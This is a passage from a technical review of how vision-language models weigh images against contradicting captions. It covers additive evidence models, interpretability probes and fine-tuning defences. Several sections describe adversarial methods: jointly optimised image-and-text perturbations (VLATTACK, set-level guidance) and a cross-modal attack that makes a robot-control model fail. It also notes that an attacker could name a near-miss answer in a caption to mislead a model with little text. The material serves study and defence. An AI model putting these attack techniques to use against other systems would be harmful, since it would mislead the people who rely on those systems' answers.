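|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.866 |

The poor results in the first column are evidence that models do not simply pick one input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text adds +3 to the log-odds, the image adds −2.9 and the prior is zero. A model that followed only the more certain input would clearly prefer the text, with log-odds of +3, while one that added the two with equal weight would be almost undecided, at +0.1. The measured log-odds fit a weighted blend much better than a choice of one input.

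The interaction term made almost no difference to the predictions. It would have improved them if, for example, models discounted a passage more when the image strongly contradicted it. In a separate comparison fitted on all 36 versions, the team also tried a random forest, which can learn many forms of interaction. It raised $R^2$ by at most 0.015.

The four generative models therefore behaved much like the additive classifiers that Hessel and Lee built, except that they added in log-odds. A sharp image counteracts a false passage by supplying opposing evidence, not by making the model ignore the passage. But every item in the experiment contained a conflict, so the results can't show whether models give the same weight to captions that match the image.

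Barua and colleagues also tested whether the weights depend on the kind of damage. They replaced blur with occlusion, which turns a growing share of randomly chosen pixels black, and replaced text noise with the gradually weakened passages described earlier. They measured the evidence again but kept the old weights. The predictions were almost as good as with newly fitted weights, with $R^2$ never more than 0.021 lower. So the weights seem fairly stable for a given model and kind of question, at least across these types of damage. The tests did not include pixel noise or a loss of resolution.

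The rule fits Gemma3-4B less well than the others, so something else affects that model's answers too. Qwen3.5-4B also departs from the rule, because it relied less on its initial preference than Bayes' theorem implies. When the team let the weight of the prior vary, it came out between 0.53 and 0.66 for this model instead of 1.

### How text can win with a smaller weight

With undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence. This is unsurprising, because a passage that calls the traffic light red states the answer, while a model has to find the light in the picture and recognise its colour.

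The table combines this advantage with the integration bias by multiplying the two ratios. The product is how far the passage moved the average log-odds for each unit the image moved them in the opposite direction.

| Model | Items | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Documents | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| | Photos | 1.40 | 1.45 | 2.03 |
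| | Real-world scenes | 2.66 | 1.44 | 3.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| | Photos | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| | Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |
| Gemma3-4B | Documents | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| | Photos | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.47 |
| | Real-world scenes | 3.77 | 1.27 | 4.78 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Documents | 1.86 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| | Photos | 2.83 | 0.62 | 1.75 |
| | Real-world scenes | 3.07 | 0.56 | 1.71 |

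Qwen3.5-4B gives image evidence more weight than text evidence on all three sets. On real-world scenes, its average text evidence was 4.77 and its average image evidence was −1.65. After weighting, the text contributed about +2.3 and the image about −1.2, so the text had clearly more influence. On documents, the weighted contributions almost cancelled out.

A high text preference ratio therefore doesn't prove that a model overweights text, because the captions may have contained stronger evidence. This applies to the ratios that led Deng and colleagues to describe models as having "blind faith in text". It also applies to reports that models favour images. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, for example, found that models increasingly favoured the plot as the competing formula became harder. Barua and colleagues point out that either weaker text evidence or a real change in the weights could cause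 this, and that measuring $e_T$ and $e_V$ at each level of difficulty would show which.

The team repeated the analysis with larger versions of three of the models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B weighted the two inputs almost equally, while the 3B version had favoured text. Gemma3-12B favoured images slightly, with ratios of 0.80 to 0.90. Qwen3.5-9B had about the same integration bias as its smaller version. Text evidence was still 1.2 to 3.4 times as strong as image evidence, so using a larger model doesn't remove the advantage of a plainly worded false caption.

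### Errors can more than add up

Even under a purely additive rule, blur and a false caption can cause far more errors together than their separate effects would suggest. Take the dog photo with the caption "a cat on a sofa", and suppose that the model must answer "dog" or "cat". It starts without a preference and gives both inputs a weight of 1. The sharp photo supplies evidence of −4, the minus sign meaning "dog", and blur reduces this to −1. The caption adds +2 towards "cat". To turn log-odds of $s$ into the probability of the wrong answer, "cat", use

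$$P(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

| Input | Log-odds for "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo, no caption | −4 | 1.8% |
| Blurred photo, no caption | −4 + 3 = −1 | 26.9% |
| Sharp photo, false caption | −4 + 2 = −2 | 11.9% |
| Blurred photo, false caption | −4 + 3 + 2 = +1 | 73.1% |

Blur alone raises the probability of an error by 25.1 percentage points, and the contradicting caption alone raises it by 10.1. Adding both increases to the original 1.8% gives 37.0%, but the actual error rate with both present is almost twice as high.

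The losses differ because a shift in the log-odds hardly changes the probability when the model is already nearly certain, but changes it a lot when the log-odds are near zero. The caption adds exactly 2 to the log-odds in both cases. This moves them from −4 to −2 with the sharp photo, a loss of 10.1 points, and from −1 to +1 with the blurred photo, a loss of 46.2 points.

A more-than-additive rise in the error rate therefore does not prove that image and text interact inside the model. To test for an interaction, an experimenter has to check whether the caption shifts the log-odds of an error by different amounts for sharp and blurred photos. If a model compared captions with the photo and relied on them more when the photo was blurred, the shift might be 1 with the sharp photo and 3 with the blurred one.

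Error rates can also rise by less than the sum of the increases from the caption and the blur separately. In the next table, the photo and blur stay the same but the strength of the caption varies.

| Caption evidence | Errors with caption alone | Errors with caption and blur | Prediction from adding the increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4.7% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| +2 | 11.9% | 73.1% | 37.0% |
| +3 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 52.0% |
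| +4 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 75.1% |
| +6 | 88.1% | 99.3% | 113.2% |

With the strongest caption, adding the increases in error from the caption and the blur predicts an error rate of 113.2%, which is impossible. The caption alone makes most answers wrong, so few correct answers remain for the blur to change.

### When the caption is worse than the blur

In this example, blur moves the log-odds by 3, so a caption does the same damage at +3 and more damage above that. With unequal weights, the caption is worse if

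$$\beta_T e_T > \beta_V\left(|e_V^{\text{sharp}}| - |e_V^{\text{blurred}}|\right)$$

The right-hand side is largest when the blur removes all the image evidence, provided the blur doesn't create evidence for the wrong answer. In the example, this maximum is 4, so a caption stronger than that would do more damage than any amount of blur.

Barua and colleagues' averages allow a rough comparison with real models. If completely blurring or blacking out the image reduces its evidence to zero, the products in the earlier table compare the effect of an intact false passage with the effect of losing the image. The product is above 1 in 11 of 12 cases, so by this measure a plainly worded false passage moved the average preference further in those cases than any blur could have. The exception is Qwen3.5-4B on documents, where the two effects were nearly equal. Individual items can differ a lot from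 these averages.

How strong a caption must be to mislead the model also depends on which wrong answer it names. A slightly blurred dog might still be easy to tell from an aeroplane but hard to tell from a wolf. The image would then provide much less evidence against the caption "a wolf" than against "an aeroplane".

*SnapBench* (2026), a test of searches that start from phone photos, gives examples of image damage causing such near misses. After a mild loss of resolution, a search for one smartphone returned the same model in a different colour. After heavy JPEG compression, a search for a box of medicine returned a different box from the same brand family. An attacker who named one of these near misses in a caption would probably need only weak text evidence to mislead a model.

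### Preference is not the same as error

Barua and colleagues treated neither answer as correct, and their log-odds compare only two answers, so their results don't directly show which attack causes more wrong answers. Suppose a blurred invoice leaves a model undecided between the number on the page, 100001, and the number in the passage, 52479. Without the passage, the model might well write a third number. The log-odds would be near zero, which looks like a moderate effect even though the answer is wrong. The measure can therefore greatly understate how much blur harms accuracy on open questions.

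It can also show a preference between two answers that the model would hardly ever give. In an audit of 90 items, Gemma3-4B gave the two supplied answers a median combined probability of about 0.00000003 at the first point where they differed, partly because the model wrote "No" with a capital letter while the team was scoring "no". Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" raised the median to about 0.6, and the team used this opening whenever Gemma3 had a passage, an image or both. When Gemma3 had only the question, the opening also referred to the model's prior knowledge.

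To check the log-odds against actual answers, Barua and colleagues had the models reason about a sample of items and choose between the two answers, labelled A and B. They asked each question twice with the letters swapped, and dropped the 20 to 25% of cases in which the model changed its answer. The choice agreed with the log-odds in 75 to 82% of the remaining cases, and in 82 to 94% of the third of cases with the strongest preferences. The log-odds are thus a reasonable guide to the models' answers when preferences are clear, but are less reliable when preferences are weak.

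Three of the four main models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The rule also fitted the larger versions, with an $R^2$ of 0.76 to 0.87, but the largest of these has 12 billion parameters. Much larger proprietary models could combine image and text differently.

### Attacks optimised on both inputs

Several research teams have searched for small changes to the image and text that together cause errors. These attacks seldom use a contradicting caption, but they show what an attacker can gain from controlling both inputs.

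Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, assume that the attacker has a public model and can query, but not inspect, a version that someone else has fine-tuned for a particular task. The attack has three stages:

1. It alters the image so that the public model's internal features differ as much as possible from those of the original.
2. If the fine-tuned model's answer stays the same, the attack restores the original image and replaces words in the text with similar ones.
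3. If this fails too, it combines the altered image with one altered text after another and keeps adjusting the image to suit each text.

The table compares attack success rates, in percent, for the full attack and for attacks on one input. The sum is the highest rate the two separate attacks could reach between them, which would happen only if they succeeded on entirely different items.

| Model and task | Image only | Text only | Sum | Full attack |
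|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA, questions about photos | 54.1 | 10.2 | 64.3 | 78.8 |
| OFA, visual entailment | 29.2 | 10.5 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| BLIP, questions about photos | 25.0 | 21.0 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| ViLT, questions about photos | 65.2 | 17.2 | 82.4 | 78.1 |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 27.2 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 52.7 |

On OFA's photo questions, the full attack exceeded the sum of the two separate attacks by more than 14 points, so it must have succeeded on many items where each had failed alone. Some of the gain may come from the renewed search for a better image. Yin and colleagues also show individual items where altering the image alone left the answer unchanged but altering both inputs changed it.

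Such cases don't prove an interaction inside the model either. In the dog example, the model still favours "dog" with blur alone (−1) and with the caption alone (−2), but favours "cat" with both (+1). Two changes that are each too weak to alter the answer can alter it together just because their effects add up.

The success rates also overstate how often the answers became wrong, because an attack can change an answer to another acceptable one. Yin and colleagues had crowd workers judge ViLT's answers to 650 attacked photo questions. The workers called 287 of them, or 44%, definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct, while the measured success rate on this task was 78%.

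In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues studied attackers who have no access to the target model and must optimise their attack on a different one. The target model's task was to find the right caption for a photo or the right photo for a caption. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255 and replace one word per caption.

Attacks tuned to a single photo and its caption often failed on other models because most photos have several correct captions, and a photo moved away from one could still be close to another. Set-level guidance therefore pushes the photo away from about five captions at once, at five image sizes, and then alters the caption to move it away from the altered photo. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for finding captions from photos.

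| Model used to optimise → target | Image only | Text only | Both, separately optimised | Set-level guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → ALBEF | 52.5 | 11.6 | 65.7 | 97.2 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 3.1 | 12.6 | 17.6 | 45.4 |
| ALBEF → CLIP | 9.0 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| CLIP → ALBEF | 2.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 13.4 |

Altering the image was far more effective than altering the text when the attacker had the target model, but the text attack did better on an unfamiliar target. This is probably because optimised pixels exploit peculiarities of one model, while a replaced word can change the meaning for any model. The new word may also make the caption describe the photo less accurately, in which case some of the counted errors are justified.

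When Lu and colleagues used attacks built on CLIP against ALBEF, adding the altered image to the altered text made no difference, although they state that attacking both inputs consistently transfers better than attacking one. Altering a second input helps an attacker only if those changes still work on the target model.

In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in model to place an image and a question close to the vector of the correct answer. Their attack then alters the image and question together to move them away from that vector, without feedback from the target model. They report that it outperforms earlier attacks that alter one or both inputs.

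### Plain noise against an optimised mismatch

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot control, seems to offer a more direct comparison. The researchers attacked OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They ran it in simulation on tasks such as putting orange juice in a basket, and recorded how often it failed.

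| Attack | Optimised? | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | No | 48.5% |
| Speckle noise | No | 53.8% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) | No | 84.9% |
| Random code added to the instruction | No | 82.3% |
| Patch on the robot arm | Yes | 100% |
| Cross-modal attack, spatial tasks | Yes | 97.6% |

The cross-modal attack searches for changes to both inputs that disrupt the match between parts of the image and words of the instruction. It causes failure about twice as often as Gaussian noise, but this doesn't show that the mismatch itself was responsible for the difference, because the noise was random while the attack was optimised with full access to the model. An optimised patch that changed only the image caused failure every time.

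The type of noise also mattered a great deal. Salt-and-pepper noise, which requires no optimisation, came fairly close to the cross-modal attack. The reported results don't include failure rates for undamaged inputs, so some of the failures under noise might have happened anyway. Yan, Xie and colleagues note that the model completes fewer of the harder tasks to begin with.

A changed instruction raises the same problem as a changed meme. One of the text attacks can replace "red" with "blue". If the robot then picks up the blue object, it has followed its new instruction, but the trial still counts as a failure. This is another reason not to treat these rates as estimates of how a false caption would affect an image classifier.

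### The closest direct comparisons

The most direct test would apply swapped captions, blur, noise and resizing to the same images, but no known study does this. Ghosh and colleagues come close in the arithmetic part of their experiment. They turned each problem into an image and paired it with the text of the next problem in the set, so the mismatch comes from swapping existing text rather than writing false captions.

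They then damaged the images in steps. The mildest used a slight blur, the next combined a stronger blur with pixel noise, and the strongest also reduced the contrast. In separate tests, they kept the images clean and deleted or replaced 8%, 18% or 35% of the characters in the text. Because the stronger image levels mix several kinds of damage, the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from that of blur. They also didn't damage image and text together or test resizing.

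*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* tests three kinds of pixel noise, each at five severities, on one set of photo questions, and tests damaged text in separate runs. But the text damage consists of random character edits, so it never supports a wrong answer. Basavaraj and Chandel's test, described earlier, crosses false documents with blur but doesn't include noise or resizing.

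## What happens inside a model when image and caption disagree

A model that receives a sharp photo of a dog with the caption "a cat on a sofa" and answers "cat" could have gone wrong in three ways:

- In a perception failure, the information that the photo shows a dog never reaches the model's later layers in a usable form.
- In a weighting failure, the information is there, but the caption has more influence on the answer.
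- In source confusion, the model has registered both "dog" and "cat" but answers as if the question were about the caption.

Perception failure, poor weighting of the photo against the caption, and source confusion can all produce the same wrong answer, so researchers examine the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a hidden state what the photo shows. If no probe can do this, a perception failure is likely. If a probe identifies a dog in the photo equally well whether the model answers "dog" or "cat", the problem is probably the weighting. To test for source confusion, researchers keep the photo and caption the same but change the question from what the photo shows to what the caption says. If neither the hidden states nor the answer changes, the model is not using the part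 of the question that specifies the source.

Perception failure is a more natural explanation for errors on blurred images than for errors with false captions. Blur removes information before the language model receives the image. In most generative models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a caption placed after the image can't change the image tokens' vectors.

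### Asking about the image or the caption

Hua and colleagues tested all three explanations. They took pictures from five image-recognition datasets, including the tiny CIFAR photos, everyday objects from Pascal VOC and a set of birds labelled by main colour. For each picture, they chose a wrong class at random and put it into a caption template. They then asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report either the picture's class or the caption's. As a baseline, they also gave each model only the input it was asked about.

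Accuracy fell for almost every model on every dataset when the image and caption disagreed, and most of the wrong answers named the class from the input the question wasn't about. The picture misled InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision more than the caption did, since they lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL handled both questions well on Pascal VOC but reported the caption's class for many CIFAR photos.

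On Pascal VOC, probes recovered both the picture's class and the caption's class with high accuracy from all but the early layers, whichever input the question was about. This is evidence against a perception failure on that dataset. Another set of probes predicted whether picture and caption matched, and their accuracy approached 100% in the final layers. It peaked later than accuracy for the separate classes, which suggests that the models first register each input and then compare them. These match probes also worked on classes absent from their training data, best in the middle layers, so they had learned more than a list of matching pairs.

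A probe shows that information is present, but not how prominent it is. To measure prominence, the team sorted the hidden states into as many clusters as there were classes, without using any labels. They then compared the clusters with the pictured classes and with the captioned classes, using V-Measure, a score that equals 1 when clusters and labels match perfectly. The image dominates if states with the same pictured class cluster together, and the caption dominates if states with the same captioned class do.

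On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters followed whichever input the question was about, but on CIFAR-100 they followed the caption even when the question was about the image. V-Measure scores how closely clusters match a set of labels. For questions about the image, the V-Measure for the image minus that for the caption was +0.57 on Pascal VOC and −0.28 on CIFAR-100. Across all models, datasets and questions, the difference in the last layer between the V-Measure for the requested input and that for the other input had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

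The last layer comes just before the output, so its hidden states partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. The high correlation there therefore doesn't show that the clustering causes the answer. The team reports that the bias is already visible in the middle layers, which is harder to explain as a reflection of the coming answer.

### Amplifying single attention heads

Hua and colleagues tested the causal role of attention heads, which move information between tokens, in Qwen2.5-VL. They multiplied one head's output by a factor between −10 and 10 at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Some heads, which they call promotion heads, favoured the image or the caption regardless of the question. Others, called router heads, favoured whichever input the question was about. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, after they amplified one head of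 each kind tenfold.

| Question about | Dataset | Unchanged | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| | Bird colours | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| Caption | Pascal VOC | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| | Bird colours | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

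The image head improved answers about images but worsened answers about captions, and the caption head did the reverse. The router head improved both on Pascal VOC. The team had found these heads with only 100 Pascal VOC pairs, so the heads' similar effects on other datasets suggest a fairly general function.

Amplifying the router head also changed the clusters. The V-Measure difference for CIFAR-10 pictures moved from −0.19 to −0.03, so the caption became less dominant. But the V-Measure difference and accuracy don't always move together. For questions about captions on the bird photos, intervening on the router head increased the difference slightly while accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

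The CIFAR-10 errors could come from weighting, source confusion or both. Amplifying the image head, which shifts the balance towards the picture, raised accuracy by about 13 points. Amplifying the router head, which strengthens the effect of the question, raised it by about 10. More than half of the answers were still wrong in either case. A tenfold amplification is far outside a head's normal range, so the results show what a head can do but not how much it usually contributes. The team studied heads one at a time and left their interactions to future work.

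### A blue banana

The clearest evidence that a model can encode an image correctly and still give the wrong answer comes from images that conflict with the model's learned associations rather than with a caption. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. A model that answers "yellow" either failed to encode the blue or encoded it but answered from its learned association between bananas and yellow.

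The team ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, and measured the distance between the hidden states. A larger distance means the model distinguishes the two pictures more strongly. If perception were the problem, the distance should be much smaller when the model wrongly answered "yellow". Instead, the average distance for correct answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that for wrong ones, depending on the model. The difference was statistically significant for four models, and for three of those the distance was larger when the answer was wrong.

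Some of these comparisons rest on few errors. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, followed its expectation on only 22 of the 493 pictures. InternVL2 is a better test because it made 212 such errors and gave 281 correct answers. Its ratio was 0.96.

Linear probes gave a similar result. They could read out the visual attribute a tenth of the way through the network, with an AUC of at least 0.86 in every model probed (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Halfway through, the AUC was about 0.99 or higher. The probes' average confidence differed by no more than about 0.02 between pictures the model later got right and pictures it got wrong. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the probes could have detected something correlated with the colour, and that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a more direct test.

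They also compared seven models and found that the share of correct answers correlated strongly with the gap between the final scores for "blue" and "yellow" (0.85), but not significantly with the distance between hidden states (0.20). This is weaker evidence than it appears. The team counted an answer as correct if "blue" had the higher final score, so models with a larger average gap in favour of "blue" will almost inevitably have more correct answers. The distances are also hard to compare between models, because their typical size varied by a factor of 47. The comparisons within each model are more convincing.

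To locate the colour information, the team used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. They ran a model on the blue banana and, at one layer, replaced its hidden states with those from the yellow banana. Replacing the states of all tokens changed 60 to 84% of answers from the pictured colour to the expected one. This is unsurprising, since the later layers then receive the same input as in the yellow-banana run.

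Replacing only the image tokens' states changed 51 to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text tokens' states changed at most 2%. Replacing only the last token's state changed at most 1%, probably because the later layers could still retrieve "blue" from the image tokens. So at that depth, the image tokens still held most of the colour information that decided the answer.

The experiment didn't test captions. Its only text was the question, which was identical in both runs, so the small effect of the text tokens doesn't mean that captions have little influence. A caption that says "a yellow banana" would give the text tokens a competing answer. Although the blue banana experiment can't prove it, weighting is a likely explanation for caption errors too, because a false caption competes with an intact picture just as a false expectation does.

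If the model has encoded the colour, strengthening that signal should correct some errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues calculated the average difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures and added a multiple of it to every token. This method and a more selective version raised accuracy on 293 test pictures by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in three models. For InternVL2, the simple method raised accuracy by 3.4 points when applied at layer 3 but by only 0.3 at layer 26. The modest gains suggest that information a probe can easily read may still be hard to turn into the right answer.

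### Uncertainty and switching between layers

Deng and colleagues found that models tend to follow the input they are more certain about. For *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of coloured shapes and varied their difficulty, for example by shrinking the target or partly covering it. The accompanying text gave a different colour, either directly ("The square is blue") or through a clue, such as saying that the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They used only cases that a model answered correctly when given the picture alone and when given the text alone, so an inability to read the picture can't explain why the model followed the text.

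They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's answer when it has only one input:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the token $y$. Entropy is close to zero if the model is almost certain of one token, and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. If $H_t$ is the entropy with the text alone and $H_v$ with the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

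$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t-H_v)}{H_t+H_v}$$

If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, $\Delta H$ is −1. Negative values mean the model is more certain about the text.

In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of $\Delta H$ at which they followed each input half the time. The balance point was negative for the Qwen models, meaning they followed the image unless the text was considerably easier. It was near zero or positive for the LLaVA models.

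The balance point can also show a preference that is not visible in plain counts. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but its balance point was closer to zero. It followed the image so often largely because these pictures were easy for it. The balance point resembles Barua and colleagues' integration bias, but integration bias is based on evidence for two specific answers instead of uncertainty over all tokens.

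Zhang and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, to see which answer the model would give if processing stopped there. They counted how often this answer switched between the image's and the text's across layers. Near the balance point, LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times on average, compared with 0.71 times when one input was clearly easier. All the models showed the same pattern.

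As a control, the text named the colour of a different shape, which kept its structure similar but removed the contradiction with the picture. Switches became rare, averaging 0.35 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example. In another example, the team paired one picture with three texts of increasing difficulty. With the easy text, the model favoured the text's answer from early on, and with the hard text, it ended up favouring the picture's. With the medium text, the two answers stayed nearly tied through many layers.

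The team believes that this switching explains why models seem undecided when the inputs are balanced. But the switching could also happen just because two answers have almost equal scores, so that a small contribution from any layer is enough to change which one is ahead. The logit lens adds some uncertainty too, because it applies the output step to hidden states from layers for which the model didn't learn that step.

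Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the same technique to find the layer at which the pictured colour permanently overtakes the expected one. On average, this happened between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. A model could reach this point fairly late and still usually favour the pictured colour. LLaVA-OneVision reached it at 60% and favoured the pictured colour in 96% of cases, while InternVL2 reached it at 66% and favoured the pictured colour in only 58%.

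### The argument from training data

None of these experiments explains why text influences some models so much. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on much more pure text than image-text data could be the cause, and they support this with a theorem about a model's expected loss (its average error on new examples).

Suppose the training data contain $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples that combine images and text. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives these upper limits, which hold with high probability:

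$$\text{loss on text} \lesssim a_{\text{txt}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon + g$$

$$\text{loss on image-text data} \lesssim a_{\text{mul}} + \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon + g$$

The terms $a_{\text{txt}}$ and $a_{\text{mul}}$ are the lowest losses the model could achieve on each kind of data if it specialised in that kind. The term $g$ covers the error from having limited examples, and is the same in both lines. The term $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the model's losses on the two kinds of data, over all permitted settings of its parameters.

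If 90% of the examples are pure text, the limit for text includes only $0.1\varepsilon$, while the limit for image-text data includes $0.9\varepsilon$. Intuitively, training minimises the average loss over all examples, so the larger group has more influence on the model's final parameters.

The proof assumes that the model trains on both kinds of data together and finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. It treats the examples as independent draws from two fixed distributions. It also limits how large the model's weights and the loss can be, and how sharply the loss and the activation function can change with their inputs. Joint training is a considerable simplification, because many vision-language models start from a language model already trained on text.

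Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't prove that models will favour text. It gives only upper limits on loss, and a higher limit doesn't imply a higher actual loss. It also doesn't cover conflicts, because the image-text examples all have one correct answer and the proof never considers an image and caption that disagree. A model could do worse on image-text data in general and still follow the image whenever it conflicts with the caption. Deng and colleagues say only that the imbalance may lead to a preference for text.

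The argument also does not easily explain why some models favour images. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision also contain language models trained on large amounts of text, yet in Hua and colleagues' tests the picture misled them more than the text did. Even a model with no bias from training could follow the text if the text gave stronger evidence.

The mix of fine-tuning data does matter, though not in the way the theorem might suggest. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B with and without text-only examples, keeping the total number of examples the same. The model trained with text-only examples was better at distinguishing matching captions from contradicting ones, while the model trained without them tended to reject captions indiscriminately, including helpful ones. Because the experiment involved only a small amount of additional training, it can't show what caused the original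 preference.

### How mixed processing can give an additive result

An additive rule predicted models' preferences well in Barua and colleagues' tests. It seems odd that it did so well, because attention in a transformer can mix the image and caption at any layer, and other studies the team cites found that it does mix them.

Transformers rely heavily on addition, which may explain why the effects of the image and caption roughly add up. Each layer adds its output to a running total for every token. After the final layer, the model rescales the last token's total and converts it into a score for each word. The log-odds between "cat" and "dog" are the difference between their scores. If some heads raise the score for "dog" because of the photo and others raise the score for "cat" because of the caption, the log-odds will be close to the sum of these two effects, even if other heads mix the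 inputs for other purposes.

Attention can also look additive when judged only by the model's outputs. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so a caption may take some of it away from the photo. If the caption takes about the same share every time, the photo's contribution shrinks by a constant factor. In the additive rule, this would appear as a lower weight for images, not as an interaction.

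Addition could also produce the switching between layers. Suppose three successive layers add +2, −3 and +2 to the log-odds for the caption's answer. The running total is +2, then −1, then +1, so the favored answer switches twice even though each layer only adds to the total.

Image and text do interact at least to some extent inside the models. Probes could detect whether a picture and caption matched, which a sum of separate image and text scores can't do in general, as the example with the Hessel and Lee test showed. The models therefore seem to encode the mismatch without using it much to adjust the caption's influence from one item to the next. They could still discount all contradicting captions by a similar amount, which would appear as a lower text weight in the additive rule.

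The additive rule doesn't identify the circuit, the components and connections that produce the answer. In one model, separate heads could carry the evidence from the photo and the caption to the last token. In another, early layers could merge both inputs into a single vector, and later layers could read the stronger answer from it. Both models could produce the same log-odds for every combination of blur and text noise, so more of these measurements wouldn't distinguish them. Barua and colleagues therefore present their rule as a description of what models compute, not how they compute it.

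Interventions could test whether the model keeps evidence from the photo and caption separate or merges it into one vector. Disabling a head that carries only the photo's evidence should leave the caption's contribution unchanged, while damaging a merged vector should affect both. The promotion heads in Qwen2.5-VL are obvious candidates for this test, but Hua and colleagues measured how these heads affect accuracy and clustering, not how they affect the evidence from each input. A caption head could strengthen the caption's contribution or weaken the photo's, and accuracy would change in the same direction either way.

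## Detecting and resisting mismatched captions

A common defence against image corruption is to train a model on blurred and noisy pictures with their correct labels, so that it still recognises what a damaged picture shows. This training does not help against a false caption on a sharp picture, because there is no lost visual evidence to recover and the caption adds as much evidence for its wrong answer as it did before the training.

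In the earlier dog example, the sharp photo contributed −4 to the log-odds for "cat", the blurred photo −1 and the false caption +2. If training on blurred photos worked perfectly, the blurred photo would also contribute −4. The error rate with the false caption would then drop from 73.1% to 11.9% for the blurred photo and stay at 11.9% for the sharp one.

Such training could even make false captions more harmful. If the damaged training pictures come with correct captions, a model can reduce its errors by relying more on the text. These are predictions from the additive rule, not experimental results. But the training might help indirectly if it made the model better at reading clean images. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the models that answered most accurately from the image alone were the least distracted by captions.

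### Instructions and fine-tuning

The easiest remedy for a false caption is to tell the model to focus on the image, but this helps only if the model has learned to respond by giving the caption less weight. In Deng and colleagues' tests on photos, the instruction recovered only a small part of the accuracy that LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost when captions contradicted the images. The gain was 5.6 percentage points over the original prompt, which already warned that the text might contain mistakes.

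Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters instead. The team used 1,000 examples, split equally among text-only examples, ordinary photo questions, and photo questions with matching, contradicting and irrelevant text. This helped far more than the instruction did on photos. The table shows percent accuracy on the team's four tasks. All the photo questions used for fine-tuning came from the same dataset of everyday photos, so the other three tasks test whether the gain carries over.

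| Model | Task | Contradicting text, original | Contradicting text, instruction | Contradicting text, fine-tuned | Matching text, original | Matching text, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Photos | 28.7 | 34.3 | 71.3 | 92.3 | 87.6 |
| | Documents | 10.0 | 9.8 | 42.8 | 90.8 | 75.5 |
| | Maths | 19.7 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 74.8 | 68.7 |
| | Web pages | 62.5 | 54.8 | 69.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
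| Qwen2-VL-7B | Photos | 50.8 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 92.8 | 87.0 |
| | Documents | 57.5 | 57.8 | 84.3 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| | Maths | 28.9 | 29.3 | 40.3 | 77.8 | 74.0 |
| | Web pages | 86.5 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

(The team also reports 55.3% as LLaVA-NeXT-7B's original score on web pages with a false brand name. The instruction didn't improve on either figure.)

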